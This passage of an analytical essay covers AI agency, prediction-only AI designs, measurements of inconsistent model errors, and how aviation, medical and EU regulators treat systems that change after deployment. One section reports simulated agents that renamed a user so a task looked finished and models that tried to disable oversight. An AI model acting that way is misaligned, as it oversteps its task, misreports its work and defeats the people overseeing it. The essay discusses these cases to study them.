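In July 2026 much of this was still only a design. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the first stage but give no finished algorithm for it. Their main result is a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are.

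The proof rests on the idea that one mistake seldom does great harm when the surrounding code checks every answer, so a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. Suppose it would need 20 such mistakes, each of which happens by accident one time in ten. The chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰ if the mistakes are independent, but one in ten if a single flaw produces them all. Reactor analysts face the same problem when the same misjudged friction value applies to three cooling loops.

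Bengio and colleagues argue that coordinated mistakes are rare among possible predictors, and that nothing in the training would favour them. The claim about training is persuasive if the training ignores consequences, but the claim that such mistakes are rare needs testing on a working system. A neural network tends to use the same internal parts for related questions, so its mistakes on those questions tend to occur together.

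The guarantee also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop anyone from putting the predictor inside an agent. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to raise profits, carry out that action, and repeat. The result would be an agent in Karnofsky's sense, with Scientist AI doing the calculation.

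### Forecasts that change what happens

The main objection to any AI that only predicts is that people act on its predictions, so it changes the world anyway. Suppose that 1,000 drivers choose each morning between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge takes 10 minutes when it is empty and a minute more for every 50 drivers who use it. If an app forecasts 10 minutes, everybody takes the bridge, and each extra minute in the forecast sends 50 drivers to the tunnel. For a forecast of *f* minutes, between 10 and 30,

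drivers on the bridge = 1,000 − 50(f − 10)

actual time = 10 + drivers/50 = 40 − f

Suppose drivers see a forecast of how long it will take to cross a bridge. If the forecast is 30 minutes, drivers avoid the bridge and crossing takes only 10. If it is 10 minutes, so many drivers choose the bridge that crossing takes 30. Only a forecast of 20 minutes turns out to be correct.

Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate. If an app announces a petrol shortage, drivers may rush to fill their tanks and cause one, whereas if it announces that there is plenty, they stay at home and the supply lasts. Both would be accurate, so something other than accuracy must determine which forecast the app should make, and that will also determine whether the town runs out of petrol.

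Suppose that a shortage follows 99 per cent of the app's shortage announcements, while its reassuring announcements prove right only 90 per cent of the time. If developers carelessly reward the app for being right after publication, it will learn to announce shortages, although nobody wants one. Chan and colleagues cite 2020 research on a milder version of this problem: depending on their training, simple predictive algorithms can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

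The Scientist AI design deals with the training problem by using a fixed set of data and never learning from the effects of its own answers. It also treats a published forecast as something set from outside. The question becomes "If someone made the app show 30 minutes, how long would the bridge take?", and the answer is 10. Each number the app could show has one such answer. This is different from asking how long the bridge takes on days when the app shows 30. The bridge is slow on those days because there has often been a crash, but making the app show 30 doesn't cause a crash.

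*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a study of predictions that affect their own outcome, points out that when several announcements would be accurate, the surrounding code, rather than the predictor, now has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues want the rule for such choices to be written in advance and open to audit.

The objection is therefore right that any widely used predictor influences people. That doesn't make the predictor an agent, since a speed bump influences people too and isn't one. But the objection does refute the hope that a tool leaves every decision to its users. Whoever wrote the rule for publishing the petrol forecast made a decision for the whole town, probably without any of the drivers knowing.

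### Why frozen weights do not make a model passive

Developers call the numbers that a model learns its weights. Once they freeze the weights, the model is strictly a fixed-rule system, because the same input always gives the same probabilities for each possible reply. But the input includes everything in the conversation so far:

probabilities for the next reply = F(weights, conversation so far)

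Suppose a user asks an AI model for tomorrow's temperature, gets it in Fahrenheit, and tells the model to use Celsius from now on. When she repeats her question, she gets the answer in Celsius. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation, and contrast it with a robotic gripper that revises its own parameters when it drops things. Someone who sees only the user's latest message would think the model had changed its rule, while an engineer who sees the full input would not. Formal tests of agency that look for a changing rule also depend on which of these viewpoints is used.

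Freezing the weights still lets developers test exactly the model that people will use, and it prevents the model from drifting over the months as the adaptive motor controllers did. If conversations carry nothing over from earlier ones, each one starts from the same point. But tests can cover only a tiny part of what users might type. Twenty messages with two possible versions of each can form more than a million conversations.

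Tools in the everyday sense, such as programs that search the web or run code, make a larger difference. Miehling and colleagues say that an agent is in practice a language model with access to tools like these. A person supplies a goal, and the model proposes a step towards it. A tool carries out the step, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This is feedback in the same sense as a thermostat's, and it can steer the system towards the goal from many starting points without changing the model's weights.

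Miehling and colleagues set three conditions for what they call functional agency. A system must produce actions that serve an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adjust when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. The system must choose its own means, but a person can supply its goal. The definition therefore avoids the philosophical dispute about whether a made thing can have goals of its own.

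Chan and colleagues prefer a list of features that increase agency by degrees: how much the user leaves unspecified, how much the system affects the world without a person in between, how far it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. In their example of a literature review, someone with a search engine has to choose the papers, read them and write the review, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

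The same frozen model can do either job. All four features are weak when a user asks it for a definition, and stronger when she gives it web access and asks for a finished review. We therefore can't say whether a model is a tool without knowing what people have connected it to. This partly supports Karnofsky, since programmers can leave out the step that carries out the action, but somebody else can put it back just as easily.

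### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that pursues an unwanted goal is dangerous but may be fairly predictable, because we can ask what would serve the goal. An agent that behaves erratically is harder to predict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure how much of each there is in the mistakes of AI models. They divide a model's average error into two parts:

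error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes. One model always answers 25, while another gives 15 half the time and 25 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 25. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, while the second's is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

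Hägele and colleagues generally asked each model the same question at least 30 times. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

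On every task, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain much of this, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate. However, instructing a model to reason for longer improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So length itself may not be the cause, and some attempts perhaps run long because the model has strayed from the problem.

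Model size had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In the exercise with the mathematical surface, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

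These results are easy to misread because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 9, which makes the share 36 per cent. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, which makes it 75 per cent. The larger model is much more incoherent by this measure, but its answers are closer to the truth and less scattered, so they would be easier to predict.

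Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations for intelligence and for coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is evidence about people's impressions, but it adds little to the measurements.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. If the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 9, averaging nine independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and the total error from 10 to 2, but further averaging can't cut the total error below 1. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't do this, because it can't undo its action and try again.

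They conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unwanted goal. The measurements support this for tasks with a clear right answer, which is needed to measure bias, but they are weaker evidence about goals. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time may only have misunderstood some chemistry. A system can also vary its steps while pursuing the same goal, as Romeo does when he finds a wall in his way.

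Hägele and colleagues recognise a further limit. A model's bias comes partly from failing to learn its training objective and partly from an objective that doesn't match what people wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind. They worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly.

### Agents that go beyond their tasks

A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question does no harm by itself, but an agent with tools can do things nobody asked for. Miehling and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. They also cite experiments in which some models tried to disable oversight that interfered with a goal. These cases all come from highly controlled simulations, so they show that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary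 use.

Error-incoherence is a poor guide to how dangerous such behaviour is. Suppose that one agent takes some harmful action that nobody requested in 30 per cent of its test runs, and another does so in 5 per cent. Score each run as 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right result. If an agent takes it in a share *p* of runs, then

bias² = p²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = 1 − p

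This gives 70 per cent for the first agent and 95 per cent for the second. Any harmful act that happens in fewer than half of the runs will count as mostly inconsistency, even if the agent persistently carries it through once it has begun. To tell such persistence from inconsistency, researchers have to look inside the runs, for example at whether the agent returns to the same aim after meeting an obstacle. They can also change what the aim would achieve. If an agent renames users only to make a task look finished, it should stop when nothing depends on finishing the task.

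The right remedy depends on whether agents err at random or share an unwanted aim. If the errors are random, several agents could check each step before it takes effect. If three agents had to approve a harmful action, and each would do so independently 30 per cent of the time, all three would approve it only about 2.7 per cent of the time. But if training has given every copy of a model the same unwanted aim, the copies will tend to approve the same things, and developers have to correct what the training rewards. The renamed user could be an example of either. An agent that does this once in fifty attempts may just have made a random error, but if most copies do it whenever a search fails, their training may have rewarded tasks that only looked finished.

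Limits on what an agent can reach protect against both kinds of failure, whatever causes them, but only while the limits hold.

If none of these remedies is enough, developers can decide not to release the model. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that they can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. In these terms, developers who can't rely on a model to stay within its task have lost control at one level, but they keep it at a higher one as long as they can still withhold the model.

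## How regulators treat machines that keep changing in use

An aviation authority has to certify a new aircraft system before it can fly, and most medical devices that could do serious harm need similar permission. Regulators therefore have to say what evidence would convince them that a machine will behave as its maker claims, which is much harder if the machine keeps changing after they examine it. The closest thing to "passive" in their regulations is a system whose rule for responding to inputs no longer changes in use, regardless of how it is powered, what sensors it has or how much learning went into it.

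### Learned and learning systems in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which developers train beforehand and which stays the same in flight, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service.

Suppose an airline equips 500 planes with a program that uses a camera to work out how far a landing plane is from the centre of the runway. If the program is learned AI, its parameters are the same in all 500 planes. The maker can train a better version on images from real landings, but the FAA wants evidence that each new version is safe. If the program is learning AI, each plane's copy revises its own parameters after that plane's landings. The FAA accepts that nobody could qualify every version of such a system, so the evidence would have to concern the learning process.

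Identical copies make testing much more informative. If the program completes 3,000 varied test landings without a serious error, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings of that kind. This holds for all 500 planes, because they run the same program. If the planes had been learning all winter, there would be 500 different programs, none of them the same as the one tested. One plane, for example, might have learned to follow the edge of the cleared snow at an airport with faded paint. Testing every plane would take 1.5 million landings, and the results would be out of date after the next flight.

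The maker could test the learning process instead, by running the program through 3,000 simulated winters and counting how often it learned a bad rule. That would support a similar claim about winters. But it is harder to choose 3,000 representative winters than 3,000 representative landings, because the order of events matters and what the program learns in November affects what it learns in January. The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. Airline pilots also keep learning and have to pass regular checks.

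The one serious drawback of identical copies is that they share their faults. If low sun confuses the program in one plane, the same will happen in all 500. But an investigator who finds the fault in one plane knows where else to look, and a single correction repairs the whole fleet.

### What freezing leaves unproved

Tests alone can't show the reliability that aviation requires, even for a program that never changes. For large airliners, authorities expect a failure that would destroy the plane to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. Certification therefore relies heavily on the design process. Engineers trace each piece of software to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft has to do.

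Training a neural network makes this traceability impossible. The FAA points out that a network may have thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and that nobody can trace them to the requirements above. Safety analysts also normally list the ways each part could fail, but they may be unable to do this for a network whose odd behaviour nobody has identified.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, published in May 2023, notes that a model with fixed weights can be deterministic and still give unpredictable outputs, because its response to a new input depends on how that input relates to the model's training data. A change in an image too small for a person to notice may change the output. Freezing the weights makes a system repeatable, so engineers can rerun a failure and study it, but they may still be unable to predict its response to a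 runway that was not in its training data.

EASA considers learning in operation "incompatible with current certification processes", and its roadmap strongly limits it in safety-related systems. EASA also restricts frozen models. In March 2024 guidance, it said it would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only below the two highest assurance levels, which are for parts whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It would accept models that find patterns in unlabelled data only up to the level for minor failures.

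The FAA also wants to begin with low-risk uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft. In 2024 it thought agreed methods for assuring highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It thought learning systems would probably need more than three years of basic research, and it called methods for assuring them "a lower priority".

These rules are good evidence of what experienced institutions think they can check, but not of how well the machines perform. The FAA puts learning systems second because they are difficult to assure, and it cites no accident records that compare them with frozen ones. A learning system might land more accurately than any frozen one and still fail to qualify because nobody knew how to prove it. It is also possible that a frozen system would qualify for a minor job and do it badly.

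The European rules were still proposals in autumn 2026. EASA published its first detailed specifications in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will cover individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also issued draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with little or no human intervention. This doesn't by itself allow learning in flight, because a developer can finish reinforcement learning before the aircraft leaves the factory. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) found that it was still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

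In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the human user, from sorting information in the background to operating with limited or no intervention. The levels mostly do not address whether a system changes in use. A system at a low level could revise its advice every night, and one at the top level could follow the same rule for twenty years. A regulator therefore has to ask separately how much a system may do and whether it may change.

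The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI has the same loophole that arises with frozen language models. A landing program with fixed weights counts as learned AI, but if its input includes records of its last fifty landings, two planes could respond differently to the same runway. It would be sensible to treat the stored records as an input and test the program with many different sets of them, including misleading ones. Otherwise a maker could have a learning system classified as learned just by storing what it learns in the records instead of the weights.

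The FAA's policy on agency is close to the instrument view. It tells the industry to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". An AI system may perform autopilot functions, but in the FAA's terms it can't be a copilot and isn't accountable for anything. The FAA's reasons are practical. Describing an AI system as a colleague blurs who is responsible, and a pilot who thinks of the system as a person may expect it to fail as a person would. These are good reasons for careful language in a cockpit, whether or not machines can be agents.

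### Medical software with a plan for its own changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar distinction in a 2019 discussion paper. A "locked" algorithm gives the same result for the same input every time and doesn't change with use, while an "adaptive" one changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA had mostly authorised locked algorithms until then, and a manufacturer that wanted to improve one might have to apply again. The paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in their first application.

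That idea became the predetermined change control plan. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

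Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain: the changes themselves, the method for developing, checking and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. One early device with such a plan, which the FDA authorised in 2020, guides people who are taking ultrasound images of the heart. An imaginary and simpler device shows what the parts are for. Suppose that a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and finds 90 of every 100. The plan might go like this:

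1. *Changes.* The manufacturer will retrain the program on images from two newer types of X-ray machine. It will still look only for collapsed lungs, and only in adults.
2. *Method.* The plan states where the new images will come from, who will label them, how the manufacturer will keep the test images out of the training, and what score a new version must reach. It also covers how hospitals will receive the new version and how they can go back to the old one.
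3. *Effects.* Training on newer machines might make the program worse on older ones, so the manufacturer will test each type separately.

If the manufacturer later wants the program to look for pneumonia too, that is a different job and the plan doesn't cover it.

Much depends on the details of the second part. Suppose a new version finds 93 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a test. If the test includes 400 collapsed lungs, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the new version is probably at least as good as the old one. If it includes only 100, the margin is 5 points, and the new version could well be worse.

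It also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. A plan might allow each version to be up to two points worse than the one before it, since small differences can arise by chance. Ten updates could then take the program from 90 per cent to 70 without breaking the rule. Statisticians call this bio-creep, and it resembles the slow drift of the adaptive motor controllers. Comparing every new version with the original 90 per cent prevents this decline.

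Most plans of this kind produce a series of frozen versions that someone tests before release. But the guidance also allows for changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals. In those cases, FDA officials never see the versions used on patients. They approve a procedure for making versions, and their confidence depends on whether that procedure would reject a bad one. The FAA thinks learning systems will need this kind of evidence too, but the FDA can ask for it sooner because a radiologist usually looks at the same X-ray.

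### European law on learning after sale

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The preamble describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that stays fixed after deployment can also count as AI. The definition does require some autonomy and the ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

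The Act has special provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn. One requires developers to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from how well the company's recruits perform. The company never hires the people the program ranks lowest, so it never finds out that some of them would have done well.

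Under another provision, a high-risk system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. This is close to the FDA's approach and has the same weakness. A provider who writes that the system "will improve its rankings over time" has fixed almost nothing. The exemption makes sense only if the provider specifies in the documents which aspects of performance may change and by how much.

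Unlike assessment, which takes place before a sale, liability law applies after someone gets hurt. The new Product Liability Directive (European Union, 2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product subject to no-fault liability. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The directive's preamble mentions continuous learning as one way such a modification can happen, so in principle a machine could come under the new rules because of what it had learned.

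The directive requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Suppose a robot lawnmower stops whenever its sensor detects something soft in front of the blades. Long grass keeps triggering the sensor, so the mower learns to ignore weak signals and later cuts a child's foot. It would have stopped on the day of sale, so under the old rules the manufacturer might have argued that the defect didn't exist when the mower left the factory. Under the preamble to the new directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

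Perhaps nobody was careless with the mower, although Pitt's argument about failed brakes assumed that someone must be at fault. No-fault liability lets the injured family claim compensation without settling whether anyone was at fault and without treating the mower as an agent. Manufacturers still have some defences. In many countries, one is that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A maker of learning machines may find this defence hard to use, because engineers have known for decades that adaptive systems can learn the wrong thing, even though nobody could have predicted that this mower would learn to ignore this foot.

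### Weapons whose users cannot foresee the result

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter position on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. In 2021 it asked states to prohibit those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on the rest, including on where and when they may operate.

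A machine can fail this test without learning. An anti-personnel mine follows a fixed rule, and an engineer can predict exactly what will happen when someone steps on it, but the soldier who lays it can't predict who that will be, or in which year. Restrictions on area and time address that uncertainty by limiting the result without requiring anyone to foresee it. A weapon that kept revising its criteria for a target would add a second uncertainty, and its user could no longer rely on tests of the version that left the factory.

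The United States, Russia and India have resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue mainly that the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Some governments add that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers and so spare civilians. The first argument is correct about the law, but a commander can't judge whether an attack will be indiscriminate without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit. The second depends on how the weapons perform, which few people outside the armed forces can check.

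The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to continue discussing these weapons. Detailed negotiations take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, where a group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the outcome. At the start of October there was still no binding treaty on these weapons.

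### One speed limiter under four kinds of rule

Regulators can forbid a machine to change, limit in advance how it can change, monitor it in use, or make someone pay for the harm it causes. The adaptive speed limiter from the school street shows what each approach can achieve. Suppose its factory setting is to start cutting power when the car is 5 kilometres per hour below the legal limit.

If the authority forbids changes, every limiter keeps the same setting. The authority can then learn a great deal about all the cars by testing a few. A heavily loaded car may still overshoot on a steep descent, and the limiter will repeat that error every day.

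The authority might set bounds that let the setting move only between 2 and 10 kilometres per hour. Control engineers call this method projection, and it gives a firm prediction that the setting will stay in that range. But testing the limiter at 2 and at 10 wouldn't prove that it is safe in between while the setting is still changing, as Rohrs's motor showed.

The FAA is interested in a different bound, on a system's outputs rather than its settings. A simple monitor checks the output of a complicated system and switches to a backup if it crosses a threshold. The FAA asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. One answer is that a safe system may be nearly useless, like a backup that keeps every car below the speed limit by always cutting the engine.

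Monitoring can find faults that no affordable test would reveal. Suppose a fault appears once in a million hours of driving. A test of 3,000 hours has about a 0.3 per cent chance of showing it, but 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day will produce it about once every ten days. The drawback is that somebody is in the car when it happens. This may be acceptable if the fault makes a limiter cut power a little early, but not if it affects a landing system.

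Liability gives the manufacturer a reason to predict what the limiter will do, because a company that has to pay for harm caused by what its product learns will want to know what it can learn. The incentive works best when victims can show what went wrong, which is difficult if the limiter has overwritten the settings it had at the time of the crash.

A frozen system still needs monitoring. EASA wants authorities to ask how a manufacturer will detect "data drift" after a system enters service. Data drift means that the inputs no longer resemble those the system learned from. For example, the landing program might have learned from runways with yellowish lamps, which airports later begin to replace with white LEDs. All 500 copies would be unchanged since certification, but the certification tests used the old lamps.
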